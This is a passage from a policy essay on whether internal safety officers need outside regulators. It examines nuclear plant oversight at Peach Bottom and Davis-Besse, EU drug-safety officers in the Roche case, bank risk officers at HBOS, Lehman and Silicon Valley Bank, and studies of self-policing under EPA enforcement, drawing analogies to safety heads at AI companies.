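The case made INPO's reputation. By about 2010 a grade of 5 was enough to trigger a shutdown, though it had not been at Peach Bottom in January 1986. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s, so this power was largely untested, perhaps because nobody wanted to test it. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer across the industry. INPO surely deserves part of the credit, but the NRC was inspecting the same plants over the same decades, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed. James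 Ellis, who once led INPO, wrote in a set of slides that self-regulation was "not perfect and not sufficient".

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had a review board and quality assurance staff, and both INPO and the NRC oversaw it. In early 2002, workers discovered that boric acid from leaking nozzles had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the coolant.

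There had been plenty of signs of the damage. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists filters clogged with boric acid and particles of corroded metal, deposits on the air coolers and large amounts of boric acid on the head itself. The NRC set up a task force. According to Howell, Hackett and colleagues in *Degradation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*, it was made up of NRC staff, with an observer from the state of Ohio. The task force concluded that the damage had been preventable.

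*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the task force blamed the owner, the industry and the NRC. The owner, FirstEnergy, had failed to make sure that safety issues received proper attention, which was the job of its review board and quality staff. All three had failed to follow up on experience at other plants, where two similar cases had occurred in 1987. Circulating such lessons was one of INPO's main jobs. The NRC had also not put together information that it already had or could have obtained. In August 2002, FirstEnergy judged itself more harshly, concluding that its managers had focused on production and done the minimum that the rules required.

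In autumn 2001, the NRC's staff were worried enough about possible corrosion to prepare an emergency order to shut the plant for inspection. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports the inspector general's finding that senior officials held the order back, partly to spare the owner's finances. The plant ran until mid-February instead of closing at the end of December. The NRC's managers had let a company's costs influence their decision to override their own safety staff, although Appendix B requires plant owners to protect quality staff from cost and schedule pressures.

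Inspectors had missed trouble at this plant before. In 1979 the NRC recommended a third backup pump for the system that feeds water to the steam generators, then gave the owner time to study alternatives. In 1985, before the pump was in place, a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system. An NRC team had inspected the plant's management the previous summer without detecting the risk, according to the GAO. After the failure, the agency switched to inspecting hardware, one safety system at a time.

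Davis-Besse is strong evidence that inspection, licensing and sanction are not sufficient, but weaker evidence on whether they are necessary, because the plant was always subject to them. These powers had an effect after the discovery. The plant stayed shut for two years, the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and its inspectors followed up until 2009, when the NRC was satisfied that the company had dealt with its organisational problems. The follow-up included reviews of 20 assessments by outside organisations.

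The same regulator can also be strict in one decade and mild in another. In 2008 the NRC gave Peach Bottom a "white" finding, the second mildest of four grades, and no fine after security guards had been sleeping on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* argues that managors had known about and tolerated the sleeping both in this case and in the earlier one involving reactor operators. The difference in the guards' jobs may justify some of the leniency, but a safety officer at the plant would have had reason to wonder how much support to expect from the NRC.

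### The NRC since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The deadline doesn't oblige the NRC to approve anything, but it weakens one way licensing helps a safety function, because an unresolved objection can no longer delay a decision until it is resolved. Commissioners who can lose their posts for displeasing the president are also in a similar position to a head of safety whom the chief executive can dismiss.

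*Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), a set of further proposals from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, recommends "streamlining" the NRC's Office of Investigations and Office of the Inspector General, among others. The Office of Investigations confirmed within a week that operators at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. The Inspector General's office revealed that the NRC had drafted and then withheld an order to shut down Davis-Besse. Smaller offices might still do this work, but these are the ones that check whether plants and the NRC itself are hiding something.

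Existing plants have kept most of their internal arrangements so far. Appendix B still required independent quality staff in August 2026, and INPO was still working closely with the NRC, helping it prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which an international safety convention requires. If the NRC does become weaker, these plants will show whether review boards and quality staff can stay independent as the regulator loses some of its own independence. This may take years to become clear. At Peach Bottom, 27 months passed between INPO's first clear warning and the shutdown, and for most of that time the company could point to an improvement programme.

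## Drug safety officers and the inspectors behind them

Trials of a new medicine usually involve a few thousand patients at most, so rare side effects tend to appear only once it is on sale. *Pharmacovigilance* is the work of watching for them, and drug companies do much of it themselves. They collect reports of suspected harm from patients, doctors and their own staff, judge whether the medicine could be responsible, and pass on the reports that regulators require. A new risk can lead to a warning on the label and lower sales, so the people who do this work sometimes have to give colleagues unwelcome news.

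American nuclear rules protect quality staff as a group, while European drug law requires each company to appoint one named officer, the *qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance*. Under the same law, inspectors check the system the officer runs. How much of the officer's independence comes from the inspectors, and how much from the company?

### What the law gives the officer

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a company must have the officer "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The officer must live and work in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining the company's safety system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) adds that the officer must have "sufficient authority to influence the performance of the quality system" and the company's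 pharmacovigilance. It doesn't define "sufficient". Measured against the five parts of independence, the two texts leave a lot open:

| | What the law requires | What it leaves to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to information | The company records all its pharmacovigilance information | How the officer finds out what other departments hold |
| Reporting line | An organisation chart shows the officer's place | Whom the officer reports to |
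| Resources | "Sufficient" trained staff | The number of staff and the budget |
| Protection from removal | Regulators get the officer's name and contact details | When and why to replace the officer |
| Authority to stop | Authority to "influence" the safety system | Whether the officer can halt anything |

The EU's guidance on good pharmacovigilance practice fills some of these gaps, but in weaker language. It uses "shall" for legal duties and "should" for advice on how to meet them. Romania adopted the 2012 text through the National Agency for Medicines and Medical Devices' *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013). Under that text, managers "should" provide adequate resources and a way to escalate safety concerns, and senior managers "should" motivate staff, partly through "freedom to speak and act with responsibility".

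EU law protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job, but the articles on the drug safety officer in the directive and the regulation contain no such protection. They also don't require the officer to tell the regulator about being overruled, a requirement Braithwaite proposed for compliance directors.

Vague wording has some advantages. The same rules cover a firm with one old medicine and a firm with hundreds, and a fixed reporting line or budget would suit few firms. Inspectors can also use a broad phrase to object to an arrangement that the law's drafters did not foresee. But the vagueness also means that "sufficient authority" is roughly whatever inspectors will accept, and an officer whose company is not inspected has only the company's interpretation to rely on.

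### How an inspection works

Inspectors first choose which companies to visit. For medicines with an EU-wide licence, a committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) maintains the inspection programme with national regulators, according to the EMA's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025). Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), schedules visits to the companies it considers riskiest. It also visits companies where an earlier inspection went badly or it has received intelligence about a problem, as it explained in its figures for 2021–22. EU law allows unannounced visits, but according to the MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*, companies usually get notice of routine ones.

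The company must produce its *pharmacovigilance system master file* on request. In this file, the company describes how its safety system works, including the sites where staff collect and evaluate reports. The European Commission (2020) also requires the file to contain the officer's CV, the arrangements for the officer's absence, and a description of responsibilities that demonstrates "sufficient authority". The company must also note the main findings of its internal audits there, and can delete a note only after fixing the problem. The file therefore gives inspectors claims to test and a list of known faults. That list may now be shorter because, since February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (European Commission, 2025) has required companies to record only "major or critical" departures from their procedures.

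British inspectors can enter business premises at any reasonable time and read documents about drug safety. The High Court of Justice's *Roche Registration Ltd v Secretary of State for Health* (2014) describes one visit in unusual detail because the company later sued over it. The inspectors began with a meeting about the scope of the visit, said they wanted an "open dialogue", and considered interviewing contractors by phone. They promised preliminary feedback at the end of the British part of the inspection.

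According to Peter De Veene, Roche's qualified person, companies tend to accept inspectors' findings without question, even findings that go beyond a strict reading of the law, because they hope cooperation will soften the final report. This deference may help a safety officer more than the legal text does. Managers can put off an officer's request for another department's records for months, but they will probably find the records quickly if an inspector asks.

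Inspectors grade each finding as critical, major or minor. A critical finding is a fault that harms patients, could endanger public health or seriously breaks the rules. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2016-2017* lists 37 inspections that year, with six critical and 150 major findings. In 2019–20 the MHRA made about one critical finding for every 4.4 inspections. The company can comment on a draft of the inspection report, and it proposes how to correct the faults. Inspectors may return to check the corrections, and after a critical finding they are likely to return within 12 to 18 months.

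Some breaches are crimes under British law. For medicines with an EU-wide licence, the European Commission can also fine the company that holds the licence up to 5% of its annual EU turnover, or up to 0.5% for withholding information or giving misleading answers. When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how diligently the company detected and corrected the problem, which gives the officer an argument for looking for problems. But the Commission fines the company, not an executive who overruled the officer.

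Regulators can also suspend a medicine, but this is an awkward response to bad record-keeping. When the NRC shut Peach Bottom, the plant's customers could get electricity elsewhere, whereas taking a cancer drug off the market could hurt the patients the reporting rules are meant to protect. A drug regulator's strongest power may therefore be of little use to a safety officer complaining about missing reports.

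### The Roche case

In January 2012 the MHRA began a routine inspection at the British headquarters of Roche, the Swiss drug company. Its draft report in May contained three critical findings. The most serious problem involved a programme that helped American patients with insurance and payment for medicines made by Genentech, a Roche company. Genentech and a contractor had heard about possible side effects through the programme but had not passed the information on.

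The EMA's *European Medicines Agency acts on deficiencies in Roche medicines-safety reporting* put the number of unassessed reports at about 80,000, including 15,161 reports of deaths. The programme recorded every death among its patients, whatever the cause, because it managed their insurance payments and drug deliveries. Many of these patients were presumably very ill. Some of the reports might already have reached regulators through doctors, and Roche later gave a lower total, which the authorities had not yet verified. The inspectors also found problems with how Roche had evaluated and reported about 23,000 suspected reactions from its other reporting systems and about 600 from clinical trials.

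In July 2012 the MHRA decided not to refer the case for criminal investigation. In October, at the Commission's request, the EMA opened an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines. Nobody had used the EU's fining rules for drug companies before, and the EMA had no inspectors or enforcement officers of its own, so the MHRA lent it one. By the summer of 2013, Genentech had found another 1.2 million records that might contain safety information.

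British inspectors returned in October and November 2013, visiting Roche in Britain and Genentech in the United States, and made two more critical findings. In December the MHRA told the EMA that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the corrections it had promised. A few weeks earlier, the EMA's *European Medicines Agency finalises review of medicines concerned by Roche pharmacovigilance inspection* had reported that the missing data revealed no important new safety concerns.

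Roche then sued the MHRA. It argued that the inspectors had collected evidence for a possible fine while presenting their visit as routine, so Roche had taken no special precautions. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2015 that the MHRA had acted lawfully, as Monckton Chambers' *Medicines Regulator’s Inspection of Roche was lawful, says Court of Appeal* (2015) reports. The dispute resembles the argument over whether FDA inspectors should read internal quality reports. A company's lawyers have a reason to sit in when a safety officer talks to an inspector if anything the officer says may be used in a case against the company.

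The Commission closed the case in December 2017, more than five years after it began, and imposed no penalty. Roche could have been fined up to US$685m, according to European Biotechnology's *Roche does not have to pay US$685m fine*. Taylor (2017), in *European Regulatory Roundup*, reports that the Commission imposed no fine because Roche had accepted the findings and fixed the problems, and because the missing reports hadn't changed the balance of benefits and risks for any of the medicines. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis welcomed the decision as pragmatic in *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017).

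Ayres and Braithwaite, in their enforcement pyramid, also recommend leniency towards a company that cooperates, provided the company believes that the regulator would otherwise have escalated to harsher sanctions. That is harder to believe when the first use of the fining power took five years and ended without a fine. Roche still had to pay lawyers, deal with bad publicity and sort through more than a million records, and a safety officer at another company could reasonably warn managers about those consequences.

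### What Roche's officer could see

Roche had the legally required officer, known as the qualified person. By 2007, the European Union (2007) had made this officer responsible for a system that gathered all suspected reactions reported to the company's staff. Under the older guidance, quoted in Drug Information Association training slides, companies were to give the officer "access to all sources of relevant information". The American programme dated from 1997, according to Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports*, so reports could have been accumulating for up to 15 years.

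The public evidence doesn't establish that the officer was powerless until the inspectors came. The High Court's account of the facts starts with the 2012 inspection, so it doesn't show whether inspectors had stayed away for years or had visited and missed the programme. De Veene had been in the post for only seven months when they arrived. The detailed inspection reports are confidential, and nothing public shows whether an earlier officer had asked for the American data. A refusal by managers to provide it would be a clear failure of independence. But if no officer knew that an insurance helpline was receiving reports of side effects, the problem was a lack of information, and a braver or better protected officer might have done no better.

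The timing is more informative. According to the EMA, the company itself identified the 80,000 reports at the time of the inspection. Genentech found the further 1.2 million records while Roche was facing a possible fine and a second visit. So Roche was able to find this material, and seems to have looked much harder when outsiders were going to check. This fits the dependence thesis fairly well, though it shows more about inspectors making the company attentive than about them making its safety officer freer to object.

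The EU has since dealt with part of the information problem. Under the 2025 regulation, contractors that do pharmacovigilance work must agree to let the company audit them and regulators inspect them. Taylor (2026) reports in *Euro Roundup* that the EMA updated its inspection guidance to match. These changes might not have applied to a contractor hired to help with insurance. They also did not change the article on the officer's "sufficient authority".

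### The United States

American law has no equivalent of the qualified person. Under section 314.80 of the federal drug regulations, the duties belong to the company that holds the drug's approval. The company must have written procedures for handling reports of harm, and must send the FDA any report of a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days. FDA inspectors check whether companies do this. The agency can send a warning letter or, in extreme cases, withdraw the approval.

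The FDA does require internal checkers elsewhere in drug regulation. Besides the quality assurance units in laboratories, it requires drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit with legal authority to reject a batch. EU law doesn't expressly give the qualified person a comparable power to stop something.

The EU and the United States both have inspectors, and only the EU requires a drug safety officer, but it is hard to tell from comparing them what the officer adds. The same large companies operate in both places. Any American company that holds an EU licence needs a qualified person, and the medicines in the Genentech programme corresponded to many that Roche sold in Europe under its own officer. American companies also employ heads of drug safety, although no law requires them to. And American patients sue drug companies more readily, so a company there may fear lawsuits as much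 as inspections.

It is also unclear what to measure, because a company that sends in many reports may have dangerous medicines or a diligent safety department. The Roche figures don't resolve this, since they concern reports owed to European authorities and don't show that Genentech broke American rules.

Small companies that sell in only one of the two markets would make a fairer comparison. If those in each market reported equally well, that would suggest that legally requiring a safety officer adds little where inspectors already visit. It would not show how well an officer does without inspectors, because both the EU and the United States inspect their drug industries.

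Companies that have an officer but have never had an inspection come closest to showing how officers do without inspectors. Of the MHRA's 37 inspections in 2016–17, 13 were first inspections of such companies. If first inspections regularly uncovered worse problems than repeat inspections, that would be some evidence that officers need inspectors. But the MHRA chooses companies partly because it thinks they are risky, and even an officer who has never met an inspector can tell managers that one may come.

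## Bank risk officers before and after the law required them

European drug companies have both a compulsory safety officer and inspectors, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Banks offer a slightly better test, because many large American banks appointed a chief risk officer years before any rule required one, and gave the job very different amounts of power. Their experience can show whether strong risk functions arise by choice and how much a legal requirement adds. These banks all had supervisors throughout, so they don't test what happens without a regulator.

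### The three lines of defence

Banks make money by taking risks, such as lending to people who may not repay. Each business unit can judge its own risks fairly well, but somebody has to consider them together. The mortgage desk, the bond traders and the property lenders could each stay within sensible limits and still all lose money at once if house prices fell. The chief risk officer monitors risk across the whole bank, oversees its risk limits and tells the board when a unit breaks them.

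Banks often call the risk function the second of three *lines of defence*. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the inspector general of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), describes how the three lines divide the work. The business units are the first line because they create the risks and must manage them. The risk function assesses those risks independently, and internal audit, the third line, checks for the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. The head of safety at an AI company would belong to the second line.

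Risk officers, the second line of defense, have the most awkward position. Auditors usually review a decision after it has been made, but risk officers argue about a loan or a trade while their colleagues still hope to earn a bonus from it.

### HBOS and Lehman Brothers

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank. He told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in written evidence in February 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. In November 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, told Moore he was losing his job. HBOS called this a redundancy in a reorganisation, and Crosby denied that the warnings had anything to do with it. HBOS gave the top risk job to a sales manager who, according to Moore, had never worked in risk management.

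The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial supervisor at the time, had already told HBOS that its controls needed strengthening. When Moore complained about his dismissal, HBOS hired its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG rejected the complaint, and the FSA accepted its conclusions. Crosby was then on the FSA's board and later became its deputy chairman, but he resigned from that post when Moore's evidence became public.

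The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards reported in 2013 on the failure of HBOS, which had needed a rescue in 2008. It found that the bank's risk function had low status, and that successive group risk directors lacked experience in the field and expected their next promotion to come from elsewhere in the bank. Rules on dismissal don't address the threat that such expectations pose to independence, since a risk officer who hopes to run a sales division one day has a reason not to annoy its managers.

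Moore's case is weaker evidence about why the bank failed. He was mainly worried about how it sold products to ordinary customers, while most of the losses came from lending to companies and from overseas business. Even with more power, he might not have challenged those loans. But the bank had shown everyone who worked in risk, including those who were supposed to be watching the corporate loans, what could happen to a colleague who objected.

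Madelyn Antoncic was the chief risk officer at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its 2011 report to Congress that she had opposed the bank's expansion into riskier lending. She told the commission that senior executives pushed so hard that "the wheels started to come off". In 2007 Lehman moved her to a job in government relations.

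Lehman's risk officer was supposed to guard the firm's risk limits, but Lehman set those limits itself and could change them. Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that Lehman had raised its firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion for 2007, and to $4 billion for 2008. It had also left some of its largest property and private equity investments out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in a bad market. Valukas criticised these decisions but concluded that they were within the range of business judgement that the law allows.

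The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised Lehman under a programme that investment banks had joined voluntarily. SEC staff knew that Lehman was exceeding its limits and, according to Valukas, accepted this. When the SEC closed the programme in September 2008, its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that "voluntary regulation does not work".

Both banks had removed an inconvenient risk officer without much difficulty. Their supervisors could see what was going on, so q, the chance of discovery in the model of an override, was high. But none of these supervisors thought they should punish a bank for overruling or replacing a risk officer.

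### Banks that chose strong risk officers

Two disasters are weak evidence of how risk officers usually fare. The best evidence that banks can have strong risk functions without being required to is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in the Journal of Finance in 2013. Ellul and Yerramilli started with the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) at the end of 2007. Of these, 72 were publicly traded and so published the necessary information. These 72 held 78% of the American banking system's assets.

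For each company and each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts, mostly by reading annual reports and other filings:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
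- whether the committee met more often than average

They combined these six facts into a single *risk management index* using principal component analysis, a statistical method that picks the weights that best capture how the facts vary together. This meant they did not have to decide for themselves how much each fact should count.

40% of the companies had a chief risk officer in 1994, and all of them did by 2008, several years before American law required one. The power of the job varied much more. In 2009, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the companies.

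Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger by averaging the losses on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days each year. They call this *tail risk*, and it averaged 4.7% over the whole period. They then compared each company's index in 2005 and 2006 with how the company fared in 2007 and 2008. A company whose index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between two banks, had tail risk about 10.6% lower in the crisis. It also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. A bank whose shares would have fallen 4.7% on a typical very bad day fell by roughly 4.1% to 4.4% instead, which is a useful reduction but too small to save a bank heading for collapse.

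#### Did cautious banks simply choose strong risk officers?

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without the pay causing the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this possibility. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, so their attitude to risk seems to have stayed the same after the crisis.

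They tried to address the problem in several ways. One was to compare each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any caution that stays constant, and the link remained. But a company that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, so they also looked for a cause of increases in the index that was unrelated to the company's own attitude to risk.

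Between 1998 and 2000 most banks strengthened their risk functions, and banks of some sizes did so more than others. A bank whose similar-sized peers had strengthened theirs a lot tended to have a strong risk function in later years. Ellul and Yerramilli predicted risk using only this peer-driven part of their index of risk-function strength, and again a higher index went with lower risk. The test assumes that peers' choices in 1998–2000 had no other connection to a bank's risk in 2007. That is plausible but hard to check, because banks of similar size may also have entered similar businesses after Congress relaxed restrictions on banks in 1999.

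Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes can't explain the whole link. Banks with a higher index seemed at first to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference stopped being statistically significant once they allowed properly for bank size, so it isn't clear what the strong risk officers prevented. When they split the index into its components, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the board committee's experience and activity, not with the risk officer's relative pay, so a powerful officer may not help much if nobody on the board understands the warnings.

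This evidence bears on the dependence thesis because it shows that banks can build strong risk functions without a law requiring them. Those functions probably do some good. But supervisors were examining all of these banks, and Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appointed risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors". Their results count against the appointments being only for show, but not against supervisors having prompted them. The index also can't show whether a bank overrode its risk officer. Antoncic could have scored well on several of its measures until the day Lehman moved her.

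### What the law now requires

After the crisis, regulators wrote some of these arrangements into their rules. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve adopted Regulation YY, which applies to large bank holding companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began asking large banks for stronger risk management in 2010 and turned this into formal guidelines, known as heightened standards, in 2014 (OCC, 2025). Britain's senior managers regime began in 2016 and works alongside other rules on how banks organise risk management.

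| | Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards | UK rules for large banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting line | The officer reports directly to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive | The officer is one level below the chief executive, and no business unit head oversees the function | The officer is a senior manager independent of the business units |
| Access to the board | The risk committee gets reports at least every quarter | Unrestricted, with a duty to report significant disagreements with the chief executive | Direct access whenever necessary |
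| Removal | No specific protection | The board or its risk committee must approve | The board must approve first, and the regulator must approve the successor |

Regulation YY also requires the risk officer's pay to be consistent with giving an objective assessment of risk. Under the senior managers regime, which goes further on personal responsibility, a bank must name a senior person, usually a non-executive director, who is responsible for protecting the risk function's independence. Regulators can punish individual senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their own area.

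The duty to report disagreements is fairly close to Braithwaite's proposal for compliance directors, except that the report goes to the board instead of the government. Under these rules, Moore's dismissal would have needed the HBOS board's approval, which the board might well have given. The requirement to have a risk officer probably changed less, since every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had one.

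### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Rates rose sharply in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion. The next day they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank.

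Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reported that the bank told shareholders its risk officer had stopped doing the job in April and left the company in October, and that a successor took over in December. In the meantime, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, ran risk management.

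This began with the supervisors, although it looks like erosion. In late 2021 and early 2022, Fed examiners found that the bank's risk management was inadequate for its size. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its own performance, both the examiners and the bank concluded that the risk officer lacked the experience for such a large institution. The chief executive told the Fed in February 2022 that the bank intended to replace the officer. This differs from HBOS, where the supervisor had accepted the removal of somebody who complained too much, because protecting a risk officer from removal makes sense only if the officer is competent.

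The Fed could have cited the bank for violating Regulation YY by leaving the post empty, and its supervisors discussed doing so with staff in Washington. They decided against it because the bank was looking for someone suitable. A bank needs time to find a good candidate, but the supervisors could have required temporary safeguards in the meantime, such as limits on risk-taking or an independent review, and they didn't.

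The vacancy probably didn't cause the collapse. The bank had bought most of the bonds by the end of 2021, when it still had a risk officer. The Federal Reserve OIG found that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had grown from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion in 2021. But in 2022 the bank removed its hedges, the contracts that would have protected it against higher interest rates, because it expected rates to fall. Losses on the long-term bonds rose from about $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion in a year. A strong risk officer might have argued for keeping the hedges, but the post was vacant for part of that year.

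The risk function's earlier weakness matters more. In April 2020 supervisors wrote to Silicon Valley Bank that its risk function was immature and lacked authority, tools and resources. They still rated its management satisfactory that year and the next, partly because the bank was making good profits. Examiners later found that the board's risk and audit committees relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the chief risk officer's performance, according to supervisory documents quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*. This undid much of the benefit of a direct reporting line, because the officer was supposed to check the chief executive. Executives' pay hardly depended on risk management. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, one director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

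The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* found that when the bank's internal tests showed too much risk, the bank also changed the assumptions to make the risk look smaller. The second line's main job is to catch problems like this.

Supervisors noticed problems with interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower the relevant rating when the bank failed. The Fed's review blamed supervisors for continuing to collect evidence, and it also blamed a change of policy after 2018. Congress had told the Fed to ease the rules for mid-sized banks, the Fed had put more emphasis on reducing the burden on them, and supervisors had become reluctant to escalate problems.

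A second review disputes the part about policy. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, commissioned it from a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, whose preliminary report in September 2026 assessed three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). Starling blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and decisions spread across too many people, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Three months earlier, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had questioned the firm's independence because of its apparent ties to the official who designed the 2019 loosening, which Bowman had voted for.

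Starling's second report, published on 30 November 2026, found that supervisors had known about serious weaknesses months before the collapse, but that nothing they did had fixed the interest rate problem. It attributed this to recurring difficulties that did not depend on particular officials or policies, according to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). If looser policy was to blame instead, stricter rules might help, at least until the next change of government. But if supervisors are slow under any policy, a risk officer can't count on them even when the rules are strict.

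Older evidence supports the second view. After the 2008 crisis, a review commissioned by the New York Fed found that profit pressures had sometimes overridden banks' risk management. According to the Federal Reserve's later summary, the review also found that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, particularly when the banks were making money. Supervisors were again too deferential at Silicon Valley Bank, when the new rules were in force.

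### Looser standards since 2025

In December 2025 the OCC proposed applying its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. That would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The OCC could still apply the standards to smaller banks it considered highly complex or risky. It argued that the change would let smaller banks design risk management to suit their own needs, which is reasonable for a bank with a simple business.

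Regulation YY would still require the holding companies of many of these banks to have a chief risk officer. But it has no specific protection against removal, so under the proposal those banks would no longer have a federal standard calling for board approval before a chief risk officer is dismissed. They would also lose the duty to tell the board about disagreements with the chief executive. Silicon Valley Bank never had either protection from the OCC, because it was a state bank supervised by the Fed.

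The Fed has loosened its approach too. Since a rule change in November 2025, a large bank holding company can have one "deficient-1" rating out of three and still count as well managed, a status it needs to expand freely. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had exactly one such rating in August 2022, for governance and controls, which covers the risk function. The Fed also planned to cut its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. In testimony on 30 November 2026, Bowman cited the new review to support a wider restructuring of supervision (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

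Britain has proposed smaller changes. Its rules let a bank fill an unexpected senior vacancy for 12 weeks without the regulator's approval. In July 2025 regulators proposed letting a temporary replacement stay longer if the bank had applied for approval of a permanent one within the 12 weeks. That would still put more pressure on a bank to fill the post than Silicon Valley Bank faced in 2022.

It is too early to see how any of this has affected risk functions. Most American banks will publish their reports on 2026 in early 2027, and a bank that weakens its risk officer may not suffer for it until the next crisis. Researchers could use Ellul and Yerramilli's index to compare the 30 banks that would leave the OCC's standards with the eight that would stay. They would need to add an item for who has to approve the risk officer's removal, which the index doesn't record.

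## What studies of self-regulation have measured

Research on pollution can compare strong and weak outside enforcement, which Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks could not do. The comparison is possible because inspectors visit some factories often and others hardly ever, and because governments collect figures on what each factory releases. This research measures outcomes that an independent safety officer ought to improve, such as violations, emissions and accidents, but none of it measures whether the officer can stand up to a plant manager.

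### Plants that promised to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them and fix them. A plant can promise to keep policing itself and then change nothing, which is an example of decoupling. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when plants keep the promise.

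One study used records of US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. It compared plants that had disclosed violations and committed to police themselves with matched plants that had not, measuring how often government inspections found no violations.

Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promise to regulate themselves when the regulator closely watched them and their competitors. Watching competitors may matter because keeping the promise costs a plant less if its rivals can't cut corners either.

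This is good evidence that inspection helps, but it may understate what lightly inspected plants achieve. The study measured success through inspections, and those plants are inspected less often, so a real improvement there would be harder to detect.

The results on threats are harder to reconcile with the dependence thesis. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. In the model of an override, a threat should help, because managers expect to lose more if they break their word. But the model leaves out managers' willingness. A manager who volunteers may feel bound by the promise, while one who signs under threat may do only enough to satisfy the regulator. If so, the threat crowded out a motive that would have worked better.

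The other explanation is that the threatened plants were different to begin with. Regulators presumably threaten companies they distrust, and a plant that comes forward only when threatened may never have cared much. Matching plants on their records can't fully account for differences in attitude, so how much harm the threats themselves did is uncertain.

Heavily inspected plants kept their promises best, and they know that a failed inspection can lead to a fine, so the results don't count against penalties in general either. Threats seem to work badly when they are used to extract the promise. That fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which starts with persuasion. A head of safety may get more help from regular inspections than from a regulator who threatens the company to make it set up a safety team.

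Plants with poor compliance records were also less likely to keep their promise to police themselves, so self-policing did least for the companies that most needed to change. Philadelphia Electric's improvement programmes at Peach Bottom are an example.

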